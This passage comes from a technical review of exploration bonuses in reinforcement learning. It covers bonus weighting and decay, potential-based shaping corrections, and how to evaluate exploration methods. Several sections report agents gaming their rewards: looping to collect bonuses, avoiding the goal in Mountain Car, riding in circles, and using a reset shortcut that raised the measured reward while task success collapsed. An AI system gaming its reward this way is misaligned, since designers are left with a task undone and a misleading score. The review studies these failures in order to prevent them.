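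| Weighted bonus on visit N | Visits until it falls to 0.01 |
|---|---|
| 0.02/√N | 4 |
| 0.1/√N | 100 |
| 1/√N | 10,000 |
| 1/N | 100 |

With a bonus of β/√N, doubling β makes the agent stay four times as long. N counts visits to a single state, so the agent stays in a loop of ten states for ten times as many steps. The error bonus for watching the fair coin stays at about 0.25β, so the agent leaves the coin for the goal only if β is below 0.04.

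With episodic counts, the agent wastes time in every episode. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (Forbes, Villalobos-Arias et al., 2024) derives a similar condition for DoorKey, a MiniGrid task in which the agent fetches a key, unlocks a door and reaches a goal for a reward of 1. In one setting, the bonus was 0.025/n on the nth visit to a state in the episode, and γ was 0.995. The threshold is then 0.005, so the agent gains by waiting until the bonus falls to that level on the fifth visit. The trained agent took an average of 62 steps per episode, compared with 38 for an agent with a corrected bonus. But an agent without a bonus never learned to reach the goal reliably.

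### Scale and normalisation

The effect of a given β depends on the scale of both rewards. A key may be worth 100 points in one game and 1 in another, and prediction errors may be around 50 with one network and 0.05 with another. Andres and colleagues therefore advise against adding the raw rewards. Dividing the bonus by a running standard deviation, as RND does, gives the same β a similar effect in different tasks.

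Dividing the bonus by its standard deviation can cancel part of its decline. If all prediction errors fall to a tenth as the agent learns, a standard deviation computed from recent steps also falls to a tenth, and the normalised bonus does not shrink. An estimate over all of training changes more slowly and preserves more of the decline.

Chen, Hong and colleagues (2022), in *Redeeming Intrinsic Rewards via Constrained Optimization*, compared RND with an agent that had no bonus on 61 Atari games. They estimated a 49% probability that RND did better, which is no advantage. Normalising the environment reward as well helped slightly. They also tried several fixed weights for the bonus on a smaller set of games, and none helped in every game. Making the bonus about as large as the environment reward improved RND a lot in *James Bond* but made it worse in *Yars' Revenge*.

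### Decay and moving targets

A designer can also lower β during training, so that the agent explores first and focuses on the task later. Andres and colleagues describe a smooth schedule that might lower β from 0.05 to 0.0005. Their adaptive alternative multiplies the starting β by the ratio, capped at 1, of the bonus return from the latest batch of experience to the average from past batches. If the average is 10 and the latest batch earns 4, β falls to 40% of its starting value. Because early returns can be very large, Andres and colleagues suggest averaging only over recent batches. *CIM* (Zheng, Ma and Wang, 2022) lists a more abrupt option among existing methods, which is to train on the bonus alone for a fixed number of steps and then on the task reward alone.

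Choosing when to lower the bonus's weight is difficult. In the tests by Chen and colleagues, a steadily falling weight worked better than a fixed one across the 61 games. However, *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (Forbes, Wang and colleagues, 2025) lowered the RND bonus to zero by the middle of training in *Montezuma's Revenge*, with poor results. The agent did well at first, but its score fell quickly as the weight approached zero and never recovered, apparently because it still needed the bonus to reach distant rewards.

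A changing bonus also makes Q-values chase a moving target. The Q-learning update adds the current bonus to the value of the next state, but the agent learned that value from earlier bonuses. In the loop example, suppose the agent can collect the 0.02 by waiting in one place, and has learned that waiting is worth 2. The bonus then stops completely. The next update for waiting is

Q ← Q + α [ 0 + 0.99 Q − Q ] = (1 − 0.01α) Q

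The agent keeps waiting for a bonus that no longer exists until the Q-value falls below 1, the value of the goal. This takes 69 updates with a learning rate of α = 1 and 693 with α = 0.1.

When an agent reuses stored experience, the bonuses saved with old steps are out of date. The agent can recompute a step's bonus each time it reuses that step, but this takes more computation and the targets still change.

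### One value estimate or two

The agent can learn one Q-value for the total reward or keep two estimates and add them when it chooses an action:

Q(s, a) = Q_task(s, a) + β Q_bonus(s, a)

Using two estimates makes the weight easier to change. If the designer lowers β from 1 to 0.1 in the loop example, the value of the loop immediately drops from 2 to 0.2, and the agent heads for the goal without having to unlearn anything. But the agent still chooses by the sum, so too large a β causes the same failure as before.

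The two estimates can also use different discount factors. The RND agent in *Montezuma's Revenge* used 0.999 for the game's rewards and 0.99 for the bonus. It could therefore plan far ahead for points without giving too much weight to distant bonuses. A constant bonus of 0.02 per step would be worth 20 at γ = 0.999, compared with 2 at γ = 0.99.

Burda and colleagues also treated the end of a game differently for each reward. The bonus return continued into the next game, because otherwise dying would end all the agent's future bonuses and make it too cautious to explore dangerous places. The return from the game's own rewards stopped at the end of each game. If it had continued, the agent could have kept collecting an easy reward near the start by dying and starting again.

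### Several policies with different weights

*Never Give Up* (2020) describes an agent of the same name, in which one network learns a family of policies with different bonus weights and takes the weight as one of its inputs. At weight 0 the policy is trained only on the environment reward, and at higher weights it explores more. In the loop example, weights of 0, 0.25 and 1 make the loop worth 0, 0.5 and 2, so the first two policies enter the goal and the third stays in the loop.

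Several copies of the agent act in parallel with different weights on the bonus, and all their experience trains a shared network. The policy with weight 0 can therefore learn from rewards that a more exploratory policy found. The designer can use the weight-0 policy for the task while the others continue to explore, but running the extra copies takes more computation.

Agent57, which DeepMind presented later in 2020, also learns which of these policies to use. Before each episode, a simple rule picks a combination of bonus weight and discount factor, favouring combinations that have recently produced high game scores but occasionally trying the others. Agent57 also uses separate networks to estimate the values of the bonus and the task reward. It was the first learning agent to beat the standard human reference score in all 57 games of a widely used Atari benchmark.

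### When the bonus runs out too early

A well-chosen weight does not help if the agent uses up the bonus before it has explored an area completely. Suppose two long corridors start from the same room. The agent explores a third of the left corridor, then happens to enter the right one and spends a long time there. The cells it visited on the left now give only a small bonus, and it has never collected the high bonuses further along, so its Q-values do not lead it back to the point where it stopped.

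Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues call this detachment and designed Go-Explore to prevent it. Go-Explore keeps an archive of the places the agent has reached and how it got there. For images, it shrinks each frame to a coarse grey picture and treats frames with the same picture as one place. It then repeats a short cycle:

1. It picks a place from the archive, favouring those it has rarely chosen or visited.
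2. It returns there without exploring on the way, either by restoring a saved state of the simulator or by following a policy trained to reach chosen places.
3. It explores from there, for example with random actions.
4. It adds any new places to the archive, and replaces a stored route if it finds a better one.

In the corridor example, the last cell on the left stays in the archive no matter how long the agent spends on the right. Returning before exploring also prevents a related failure, where random actions along the way keep the agent from reaching the end of a difficult route.

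The original version of Go-Explore averaged more than 43,000 points in *Montezuma's Revenge* without knowledge specific to the game. It restored saved states while exploring, which a physical robot cannot do, and then trained a policy to repeat the best routes under random disturbances. The designer has to decide which observations count as the same place, which is as difficult as choosing features for a visit count.

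### Potential-based shaping

Archives and multiple policies reduce the damage that a bonus can do, but they do not prove that it leaves the best policy unchanged. For one kind of extra reward, such a proof exists. The designer assigns each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and pays the agent

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

for moving from s to s′. The agent gains when it moves to a state with a higher potential and pays when it moves back. In a well-known failure, an agent learning to ride a bicycle earned a reward for moving towards a goal and learned to ride in small circles. It earned a reward on each approach and paid nothing for moving away again.

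Let Φ₀, Φ₁, Φ₂ and Φ₃ be the potentials of the states the agent passes through. Over three steps the discounted extra rewards add up to

(γΦ₁ − Φ₀) + γ(γΦ₂ − Φ₁) + γ²(γΦ₃ − Φ₂) = γ³Φ₃ − Φ₀

Each middle term appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so these terms cancel and only the two end terms are left. If the task continues forever and the potentials are bounded, the term with Φ₃ shrinks to zero as more steps follow. If the task ends, the designer gives the final state a potential of zero. Either way, only −Φ₀ remains, which depends on the starting state, not the agent's actions. Every Q-value in a state s falls by the same amount, Φ(s), so the best action doesn't change.

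The column of five cells shows how this can speed up learning. With γ = 0.9, the best achievable returns from the three middle cells are 0.81, 0.9 and 1. If the designer uses these as potentials, the agent receives the following rewards.

| Move | Environment reward | F | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| s₁ down to s₂ | 0 | 0.9 × 0.9 − 0.81 = 0 | 0 |
| s₂ down to s₃ | 0 | 0.9 × 1 − 0.9 = 0 | 0 |
| s₃ down to the goal | 1 | 0 − 1 = −1 | 0 |
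| s₂ up to s₁ | 0 | 0.9 × 0.81 − 0.9 = −0.17 | −0.17 |
| s₃ up to s₂ | 0 | 0.9 × 0.9 − 1 = −0.19 | −0.19 |

The agent is now penalized immediately for each wrong move, so it no longer has to wait for the reward at the goal to propagate back to earlier states. In practice, the designer does not know the best returns and uses a rough substitute, such as the distance to the goal. A poor substitute can slow learning but does not change the best policy.

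Ng, Harada and Russell proved this result in 1999, along with the fact that no other form of extra reward for single moves is safe in every environment. Bahrpeyma (2026) points out in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* that other forms can be safe if the designer knows more about the task or the reward.

### Turning a bonus into a safe form

An ordinary exploration bonus lacks this property because nothing later cancels it. A count bonus rewards the agent for moving from A to B and rewards it again for returning to A, so the total depends on the route. The bonus for a given move also changes as the agent learns, whereas Φ in the original proof is fixed.

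A later proof by Devlin and Kudenko (2012) allows the potential to change over time, as long as the amount subtracted when the agent leaves a state equals the potential it received on arriving there. Bahrpeyma warns that stored experience can break this match. If the agent recomputes the potential of the new state but keeps an old value for the previous one, the terms no longer cancel. Recomputing both restores the correct form, but the learning algorithm then works on a series of slightly different problems.

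Potential-based intrinsic motivation (PBIM; Forbes et al., 2024) applies the same idea to almost any bonus. The agent receives its bonuses as usual until the last step of the episode, when PBIM deducts them all. It increases each deduction to make up for discounting, so the discounted total is zero whatever the agent does. PBIM works only if episodes end and the bonus does not depend on later actions. ICM and RND meet the second condition, but most empowerment bonuses do not.

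The deduction grows with the length of the episode. At γ = 0.99, a bonus of 1 on the first step requires a deduction of 2.7 at the end of a 100-step episode and about 23,000 at the end of a 1,000-step episode. A more general version, generalized reward matching, can instead deduct each bonus a fixed number of steps after the agent receives it. The table shows the DoorKey results for the setting described earlier. The corrected versions also subtract the average bonus from each individual bonus.

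| Bonus | Training steps needed | Steps per episode afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| None | did not learn in 10 million | 635 |
| Uncorrected | 6.1 million | 62 |
| Deducted at the end | 1.3 million | 51 |
| Deducted after 10 steps | 1.2 million | 38 |
| Deducted after 1 step | 1.7 million | 38 |

When the method did not subtract the average, the agent whose deductions came at the end of the episode never learned the task. It received a positive reward at almost every step and a large penalty at the last, which can teach it that the places it reaches near the end of an episode are bad.

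These methods did not help in *Montezuma's Revenge*, where episodes are much longer. In the 2025 tests by Forbes and colleagues, PBIM never earned a point, and every version of generalized reward matching scored below plain RND. The proofs guarantee that the best policy stays the same, but not that the agent will find it.

### Correcting the bonus during training

Chen and colleagues took a different approach with Extrinsic-Intrinsic Policy Optimization (EIPO). Their agent maximises the sum of both rewards under a constraint: its policy must earn as much environment reward as the best policy for the task alone. Nobody knows that maximum in advance, so EIPO trains a second policy on the environment reward alone and uses it for comparison. The first policy maximises

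(1 + w) × environment reward + bonus

If it earns less environment reward than the second policy, w rises and the task counts for more. If it earns more, w falls.

Across the 61 Atari games, EIPO had an estimated 65% probability of doing better than an agent without a bonus, and 59% against an agent whose bonus followed a fixed decay schedule. In most games w rose during training, but in *Carnival* it fell near the end and the score jumped, which a schedule of steady decay would have prevented. In the games where RND helped most, EIPO's average was only slightly above that of RND with normalised rewards, and the difference was well within the uncertainty. EIPO's advantage was less consistent when the bonus came from ICM.

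An exact solution to the constrained problem would lose no environment reward, but the practical algorithm doesn't guarantee this because its approximations assume the two policies remain similar.

Forbes and colleagues' 2025 method, Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Shaping (ADOPS), changes a bonus only if it would alter which actions are best for the task. Suppose the agent's current policy is to enter the goal, which is worth 1. Waiting one step first is worth 0.99 in environment reward, and a bonus of 0.02 raises this to 1.01. ADOPS cuts the bonus to just under 0.01, so that waiting is worth slightly less than entering immediately.

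The proof assumes accurate value estimates and a learning algorithm that does not settle on a policy when changing one action would clearly improve it. Early estimates are poor, so Forbes and colleagues also tested a version that introduces the correction gradually. This version scored significantly higher than plain RND in *Montezuma's Revenge*. EIPO and ADOPS both estimate how much environment reward a policy earns, so the agent must observe that reward.

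### Potentials that depend on what the agent has learned

PBIM takes back every bonus at the end of the episode. Lidayan, Dennis and Russell (2025), in *BAMDP Shaping*, object that information keeps its value after an episode ends. They use a Bayes-adaptive MDP, in which the state includes everything the agent has observed so far, and define the potential over this whole history h:

F = γΦ(new history) − Φ(old history)

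For example, Φ(h) can be the number of different states the agent has ever visited. Lidayan and colleagues prove that if this potential is bounded and never falls during training, a policy that maximises the total return, including the extra reward, eventually comes within any chosen margin of the best return for the task. This is because the potential eventually can hardly rise any further, so no policy can gain much by raising it. The proof gives no bound on how long this takes.

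The proof also assumes that all episodes have the same length. Once the potential stays at 1, the agent receives 0.99 − 1 = −0.01 at every step, and it could avoid the remaining penalties by ending the episode early. When lengths vary, the designer therefore has to apply the remaining penalties at the last step.

Lidayan and colleagues tested this in Mountain Car, where a car in a valley must rock back and forth to gain enough speed to climb out. Each step costs 1 until the car reaches the goal or 200 steps have passed. They gave the agent three kinds of extra reward based on the car's distance from the bottom of the valley, with ten runs for each:

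- When they rewarded the current distance directly, the car got further up the slopes early on but later learned to avoid the goal and collect more of the extra reward.
- When they used the current distance as an ordinary potential, the best policy stayed the same but the agent learned no faster. They suggest that the car received negative rewards whenever it rolled back, even though it has to roll back to gain speed.
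- When they used the greatest distance reached so far, smoothed over time, the car explored further and learned to reach the goal sooner. This potential does not fall when the car rolls back.

They also converted a curiosity bonus into a safe form for a small version of the noisy-TV problem. When the original bonus was weighted heavily enough, the agent watched the television and earned almost no environment reward. The converted bonus combined the best accuracy the agent's model had reached on a fixed set of moves with an ordinary potential for unfamiliar states. Watching television could not keep raising that accuracy, and the agent found the reward sooner than it did without a bonus. The designer has to convert each bonus by hand.

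### Choosing a weight and spotting a bad one

If the agent observes its environment reward, a designer can choose the weight in five steps:

1. Train several runs without a bonus. If they find the reward regularly, a bonus may only slow the agent down.
2. Normalise both rewards, and record the average bonus in places the agent already knows well.
3. Choose a first β that keeps the weighted bonus in those places below (1 − γ)R. With γ = 0.99, a goal worth 1 and an average bonus of 0.1, β should be below 0.1. New places can still pay much more.
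4. Try weights about three times larger and smaller, with several runs each, and compare them by environment reward alone. The usual default may be too high: in the 2025 tests on *Montezuma's Revenge*, the gradual version of ADOPS learned faster when Forbes and colleagues halved the RND weight.
5. Add decay only after the agent finds the reward reliably. If the best weight differs widely between tasks, an adaptive method or several policies may be worth the extra computation.

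During training, the designer should plot the environment return, the bonus return and the episode length separately, because their sum can hide a failure.

| Warning sign | Likely cause | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| The total return rises but the environment return falls | The bonus outweighs the task | Lower β |
| Episodes get longer after the agent has found the goal | The agent delays the goal to collect bonuses | Compare the bonus near the goal with (1 − γ)R |
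| The environment return collapses as β nears zero | The agent still needs the bonus | Decay more slowly, or train a separate task policy |
| The bonus is small but its estimated value stays high | The Q-values lag behind the bonus | Decay more slowly, or use two value estimates |
| Long episodes end with a huge penalty | The deduction for earlier bonuses has grown too large | Deduct each bonus sooner |

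## Testing whether a bonus improved exploration

An agent with a new exploration bonus may outscore an older agent because of the bonus, or because of a better learning algorithm, a larger network, more training or a few lucky runs. Researchers have often changed several of these at once. When one group changed only the bonus, most of the apparent progress on Atari games disappeared. Even a fair comparison shows only how well the agents did on the tasks tested, not whether they learned as much as they could have about their surroundings.

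### What to measure

The most important measure is the environment return, excluding the bonus. Whoever runs the test needs to know the environment reward to calculate this return, even if the agent does not observe the reward. Researchers should plot the return throughout training, because a bonus can speed up learning without raising the final return. Many summarise the plot by the area under the curve, which amounts to the average return over training.

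Coverage is the share of reachable states that the agent has visited. *Value Bonuses using Ensemble Errors for Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) measures it in DeepSea, a 50 × 50 grid like the one with the diver. The agent starts in a top corner and moves down one row per step, so it can reach one cell in the first row, two in the second and so on, for a total of 1 + 2 + … + 50 = 1,275 cells. Dividing the number of different cells visited so far by 1,275 gives the coverage.

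Coverage is harder to define when the agent sees only part of its surroundings. Kayal, Pignatelli and Toni (2025), in *The impact of intrinsic rewards on exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, counted both the different observations the agent saw and the different grid positions it visited. Many positions in a large empty room look the same, so an agent can cover much of the room while seeing few new observations.

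The time to the first reward shows how quickly the agent found the goal, but a single success may be luck, so Kayal and colleagues also recorded when the agent succeeded a second and third time. The table gives the averages over five runs in a large DoorKey maze, in millions of frames. The entropy bonus rewards the agent for choosing its actions more randomly.

| Bonus | First reward | Third reward |
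|---|---|---|
| None | 1.24 | 3.19 |
| Visit count | 0.50 | 0.78 |
| Entropy | 0.59 | 3.30 |
| ICM | 1.09 | 1.68 |

The entropy agent first found the goal almost as early as the counting agent, but it was slow to learn how to reach it again and took four times as long to complete three visits.

Averages should also be reported with a measure of spread. In FourRooms, a maze with four connected rooms, the entropy agent took 2.5 million frames on average to find its first reward, with a standard deviation of 5.5 million. With five runs, this implies that one run took about 12 million frames and the other four took very few, so the average describes none of them. Three runs are common but too few to show how reliable an agent is, because an agent that solves a task half the time has a 1 in 8 chance of solving it in all three.

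### Which controls to run

The basic control is the same agent without the bonus. Any other improvement has to go into both agents. For example, the DQN variant in *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation* mixed its usual targets with the returns it had collected, and this improved the results with and without the bonus. If only the agent with the bonus had used the mixture, the measured effect of the bonus would have included the effect of the mixture.

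Andres and colleagues measured how much the bonus's weighting and the network sizes affect results in MiniGrid. In KeyCorridor, when the bonus was not divided by episodic visit counts, RND needed 10.8 million steps to reach the best return with a fixed weight and 6.0 million with an adaptive one. With smaller networks for both the agent and the bonus, RND did not reach the best return within 30 million steps. Either change made a much larger difference than replacing RND with RIDE.

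Their results also show that an average can hide differences between runs. With a smaller bonus network, RIDE counted as failing in ObstructedMaze because its average return stayed below the best return for all 50 million steps, even though two of its three runs solved the task. Comparing methods by number of steps also leaves out differences in running time. Collecting 2,048 steps took 0.9 seconds with a visit count and 1.8 seconds with RIDE.

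The bonus weight also needs to be tuned for each agent, because the best value depends on the learning algorithm. The 2016 pseudo-count agent used a weight of 0.05. When another group added almost the same bonus to a newer algorithm, the best weight was 0.0005, a hundred times smaller. Copying the published weight would have put the older bonus at a disadvantage.

### Atari games on a common algorithm

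That group was Taïga, Fedus and colleagues, who first presented the work in 2019 and published it in 2021 as *On Bonus-Based Exploration Methods in the Arcade Learning Environment*. They added several bonuses to Rainbow, an algorithm that combines improvements to DQN, and trained each version five times on each of 60 Atari games for 200 million frames. They tuned the bonuses on *Montezuma's Revenge*, as was usual. They also tested noisy networks, which explore by adding learned random noise to the network's weights instead of using a bonus. The table gives average scores for six of the games.

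| Game | ε-greedy, no bonus | Pseudo-count, simple model | Pseudo-count, neural model | ICM | RND | Noisy networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Montezuma's Revenge* | 780 | 5,028 | 4,652 | 2,796 | 5,199 | 2,435 |
| *Gravitar* | 1,999 | 1,442 | 1,338 | 1,333 | 1,246 | 1,338 |
| *Private Eye* | 26,039 | 5,277 | 12,211 | 26,364 | 19,422 | 4,340 |
| *Venture* | 1,592 | 1,356 | 1,537 | 1,556 | 1,555 | 1,646 |
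| *Seaquest* | 16,045 | 27,028 | 11,186 | 15,470 | 11,821 | 20,898 |
| *Space Invaders* | 4,172 | 2,229 | 4,218 | 4,936 | 3,232 | 9,719 |

The bonuses clearly helped in *Montezuma's Revenge*. But RND, from 2018, did hardly better than the simple pseudo-count from 2016, although its published scores had been much higher. Taïga and colleagues conclude that the recent gains on this game may come more from changes in the agent's architecture than from better exploration.

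The gains did not carry over to other games either. Six more games, including *Gravitar*, *Private Eye* and *Venture*, count as hard to explore because their rewards are sparse. No bonus visibly outperformed ε-greedy exploration in these games, and ε-greedy beat every bonus in *Gravitar*. Across the 60 games, the bonuses raised some scores and lowered others by about as much. Only noisy networks improved results overall, even though Taïga and colleagues had not tuned them.

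The ranking could also depend on when training stopped. After 50 million frames of *Private Eye*, ICM averaged about 12,200 points and ε-greedy about 130, but by 200 million frames both had about 26,000.

Taïga and colleagues tested two possible explanations for the bonuses' weak results. The first was that tuning on *Montezuma's Revenge* had made the agents explore too much in other games. They retuned the simple pseudo-count and RND on five other games, but the bonuses still helped in only a few games outside those five. The second was too little training. They extended some runs to a billion frames, but in the hard games this improved only RND's results on *Montezuma's Revenge*.

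Rainbow may already provide some of the benefit of a bonus. It stores past experience and trains more often on steps with large errors, so it can learn many times from a reward it has found only once. A weaker algorithm may need a bonus to bring the agent back to that reward.

This comparison is a limited test of RND. *Benchmarking Bonus-Based Exploration Methods on the Arcade Learning Environment* (2019), the workshop version of the study, notes that it used only the RND bonus and left out other techniques that were critical to the published result. The original agent also trained on about ten times as many frames. The study therefore compares bonuses within a single learning algorithm rather than complete agents. It shows that success on *Montezuma's Revenge* is weak evidence about performance on other games, but it does not show that bonuses are useless when rewards are rare.

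### When coverage and return disagree

Kayal and colleagues compared four bonuses on four MiniGrid tasks, using PPO with five runs of 40 million frames each. Three of the bonuses appear in the DoorKey table above. The fourth, DIAYN ("Diversity Is All You Need"), trains the agent in ten different behaviours, called skills, and rewards it for reaching states from which its current skill can be identified. The agent practised these skills for 25 million frames before it trained on the task.

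When the agent saw the grid as a list of object types, colours and states, the visit-count bonus gave the best return in all four tasks. Judged by coverage alone, DIAYN would have looked like the best explorer, because it had the highest coverage in three of the tasks, but its return was generally the lowest. In the large DoorKey maze, it never reached the goal while practising its skills. Kayal and colleagues found that it often stayed in corners and other places that are easy to tell apart, which did not teach it to fetch the key, open the door and then go to the goal.

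The ranking of the bonuses changed when the agent saw the same kind of world as an image. In a smaller DoorKey maze, it found its first reward after about 31,000 frames without a bonus, 27,000 with the entropy bonus, 93,000 with hashed visit counts and 445,000 with ICM. The difference between the first two is small compared with their standard deviations, which were above 34,000. Visit counts and ICM clearly did not help, probably because they depend on good features. But Kayal and colleagues reused the bonus weights from the first set of tests, so poor tuning may explain part of the result.

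### Comparing what two agents could have learned

Return measures success at one task, and coverage counts the places an agent visits, whether or not they are informative. Viteri and colleagues propose comparing policies by the evidence they gather. Suppose the agent is in one of several possible worlds and does not know which. Policy A explores at least as well as policy B if A's history is enough to reproduce what B would have seen, whichever world is the real one. If this holds but B's history is not enough to reproduce what A would have seen, A explores strictly better.

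For example, suppose agent A opens a box and reads the number inside, while agent B tosses a fair coin. Anyone with A's history can imitate B's by tossing their own coin, but nobody can work out the number in the box from B's tosses. A has therefore explored strictly better, even if B's observations were more varied.

"Reproduce" here means matching probabilities, since nobody can recover the exact tosses that B would have seen. A procedure called a decoder turns A's history into an imitation of B's. It may use random numbers and everything the agent knew in advance, but it is not told which world is real. The error is

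error = min over decoders, max over worlds, of d(imitation, B's real history)

where d is half the sum of the differences between the two sets of probabilities. It is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they have no outcome in common. A explores at least as well as B if, for a B-history of any fixed length, this error can be brought as close to zero as desired by letting A run for longer.

### The alarm environment

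Viteri and colleagues apply the criterion to the machine with an alarm, where the agent's first action commits it either to inspection or to playing with the display. The possible worlds differ only in when the alarm rings: at tick 0, 1, 2 and so on, or never. Inspection gives the answer as a digit with a random colour, and the display then stays off. If the agent plays instead, it sees a random digit and colour at first, then sets each later digit by pressing one of two buttons, while the colour stays random. In both modes, display readings alternate with alarm readings, so the agent notices when the alarm rings.

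An agent that inspects does no worse by this criterion, because a decoder can copy the agent's alarm readings and generate the display readings from the known rule that the display follows.

The reverse does not work, because an agent cannot tell from silence whether the alarm will ever ring. After 1,000 alarm ticks of silence, its history would be the same whether the alarm was never going to ring or was going to ring at the next tick. A decoder that outputs "it will ring" with probability p is wrong with probability p in the first case and 1 − p in the second, so its worst-case error is at least 1/2. Waiting longer does not help, because the alarm could still ring later. A policy that inspects with probability s has a worst-case error of (1 − s)/2.

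The next table shows what the best policy does under different bonuses. For bonuses that depend on the agent's beliefs, the agent initially assigns probability 1/2 to the alarm never ringing, 1/4 to it ringing at tick 0, 1/8 to it ringing at tick 1, and so on.

| Bonus | Best policy's first action | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Visit count, total over at least 64 observations | Play | The display keeps producing all four labels |
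| Surprisal, discounted | Play | Every new colour is a coin toss |
| Empowerment, discounted or averaged over time | Play | The buttons control the digit only while the display is on |
| Information gain, discounted or over a fixed time | Inspect | The answer comes at the first step |

With a surprisal bonus, inspecting and playing both earn 2 bits at the first step, because each shows one of four equally likely combinations of digit and colour. After that, a playing agent earns another bit from the colour each time it reads the display, while an inspecting agent earns nothing because its display is blank. Playing is therefore better for every discount factor between 0 and 1.

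An agent rewarded for information gain gets no reward from observing the colours, because they do not depend on which world it is in. If it inspects, it gains 1 bit immediately. After the first alarm reading, its total gain averages 1.5 bits, compared with 0.81 bits if it had chosen to play instead.

### Where information gain succeeds, and the limits of the criterion

Whether information gain favours inspection depends on how the rewards are added up. If the agent counts all future gains equally and has unlimited time, inspecting and playing both earn 2 bits in the end. After n silent ticks, a playing agent assigns probability 1/(2ⁿ + 1) to the alarm ringing later. This is below 0.1% after ten ticks, so on average the agent has almost nothing left to learn. Its evidence is still incomplete under the criterion, because the decoder has to work in every world, including those where the alarm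 rings very late. Someone who cares only about average performance could reasonably find this requirement too strict.

When the number of possible worlds is finite and the agent starts by giving each of them some probability, its average error limits its worst-case error. If the least likely world has probability a, an average error of ε means an error of at most ε/a in any world. Viteri and colleagues prove that, under these conditions, undiscounted total information gain always ranks a strictly better explorer higher. The same holds for the Brier reward, which sums the squared changes in the agent's beliefs.

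Some rewards for changing beliefs can favor learning less over more steps. Suppose there are four hidden bits, so 16 equally likely worlds. One option reveals all four bits at once. The other reveals three of them one at a time and never the fourth. If the reward is the sum of the absolute changes in the probabilities, the first option earns 15/16 + 15 × 1/16 = 1.875. Each step of the second option rules out half of the remaining worlds and earns 1, for a total of 3, so the agent prefers the second option even though it reveals less. Information gain ranks the options correctly, giving 4 bits for the first and 3 for the second.

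The results describe policies that maximise each bonus perfectly. They don't show what an agent will do during training, when it may inspect by chance and store the answer. There is also not always a best policy under the criterion, for example when an agent can read only one of two hidden bits.

Viteri and colleagues also construct a score that always rises when exploration strictly improves, but no general algorithm can compute it. They tested simpler versions by planning three-step policies in 22 small sets of worlds. One version had a lower error than the Brier reward on longer histories in 18 cases, tied in two and lost in two. They designed this presentation after looking at the cases, and an earlier benchmark had produced no wins over Brier. For now, the criterion is more useful for building small test environments with a known right answer than for scoring agents in large ones.

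### Searching for a reward, and a shortcut that broke it

All these bonuses were designed by people. Metoyer (2026), in *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut*, instead let a computer search for a reward and then tested it on a task that had played no part in the search. The rewards pay for four events in MiniGrid: seeing a new view, picking up an object, dropping one, and changing the state of a door or opening a box. Each event has a "need" h between 0 and 1, which starts at 0.5. The event lowers the need, and the need may refill over time. The agent earns the drop in

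V = Σ w h²

where the sum is over the four needs and w is the weight of each. The search set three numbers per event: the weight, the amount by which the event lowers the need, and the refill rate. In the reward it selected, picking up an object has a weight of 0.632 and empties the need. The first pickup therefore earns 0.632 × 0.5² = 0.158. That need never refills, so later pickups in the same episode earn nothing.

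Metoyer tried 120 candidate rewards with an evolutionary search, which concentrates on settings similar to those that have done well, and another 120 drawn at random. Metoyer trained PPO agents with each candidate on two tasks, with three runs per task, then gave the best three from each search ten fresh runs per task. All three finalists from the evolutionary search scored lower in the fresh runs, and the top one fell from 0.707 to 0.587. Such a drop is expected when the highest of many noisy scores are retested, although the finalists from the random search scored higher. Without the fresh runs, the evolutionary search would have looked clearly better. The final tests showed no reliable difference between the two selected rewards on the two training tasks.

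The new task was a version of KeyCorridor. The table gives the success rate averaged over training and the number of runs that ended with a success rate of at least 90%.

| Added reward | Average success | Runs that solved the task |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.004 | 0 of 20 |
| Episodic novelty | 0.064 | 0 of 20 |
| Selected by random search | 0.298 | 0 of 20 |
| Selected by evolutionary search | 0.457 | 4 of 20 |
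| Written by hand | 0.768 | 20 of 20 |

The evolved reward was useful on a task it had not been selected for, though four successes in 20 runs are compatible with a true success rate from 6% to 44%. The hand-written reward did much better on this task. It also rewarded exploring, but the only pickups it counted were keys and the only door it counted was the locked one, so its designer had built in information about which objects mattered. On one of the training tasks, where the hand-written reward used general events, it averaged 0.073, compared with 0.349 for the evolved reward.

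Metoyer then retrained agents with the evolved reward on DoorKey and gave them an action that set all four needs to zero. Taking this action at the start of an episode earns 0.25 × (0.554 + 0.632 + 0.966 + 0.406) = 0.64, the most an agent can get from this reward in an episode. Picking up the key and opening the door then earn no bonus, because those needs stay at zero.

Average success fell from 0.829 to 0.136, and the number of runs that solved the task fell from all 20 to 4. Agents with no added reward had averaged 0.286 in a separate set of runs. But the added reward per episode rose from 0.592 to 0.637, so anyone watching only that number would have seen an improvement. The search had never included the reset action, so it could not have selected against that action.

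Metoyer published the tests and the prediction rule before the search began, so he probably didn't choose them to suit the results. But the evidence comes from only one new task, one set of PPO settings, and a reset test with one reward on one task.

### A checklist for judging a claim

1. Compare the agent with one that differs only in the bonus. The learning algorithm, network, number of frames and scaling of rewards should be the same.
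2. Check how many settings the researchers tried for each method and on which tasks. The tasks used for tuning should not be the only ones that show a gain.
3. Look at the environment return over the whole of training. A rising bonus return is not evidence of success.
4. Look for results on easy tasks as well as hard ones, since a bonus can lower the score where the agent does not need it.
5. Ask for the individual runs. If the researchers picked the best of many versions, they should have tested it again with fresh seeds.
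6. Check how soon the agent reached the reward again after finding it once.
7. If the claim is about coverage, find out what was counted and whether random changes on a screen could raise the number.
8. Add a source of noise that the agent can control, and a choice between that noise and a useful observation. The agent should take the useful observation.
9. Add any shortcut that the agent might find in real use, such as a way to reset its own bonus, and train it again.

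## Why a bonus cannot replace a reward the agent never observes

Parisi and colleagues reject the idea of having the agent maximise an exploration bonus when it receives ⊥ instead of a numerical reward. They write that auxiliary rewards may improve exploration but "cannot replace" the environment reward. That reward remains unobservable, so the agent cannot directly maximise the sum of environment rewards.

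Unobserved rewards are a different problem from rare rewards. *Beyond Optimism* (2024) describes a grid in which the agent has to push a button before it can learn the best policy, even though nearly every tile gives an informative reward. Pushing the button lowers the agent's reward. A bonus can help there because it may lead the agent to the button. If there is no such button, no bonus can help, as the following example proves.

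### Two environments that look the same

An agent presses one of two buttons at every step. RIGHT always gives a visible reward of 0, and LEFT always shows ⊥ in place of its reward. LEFT's actual reward is +1 in an environment called Plus and −1 in an environment called Minus. Everything the agent can see is the same in both.

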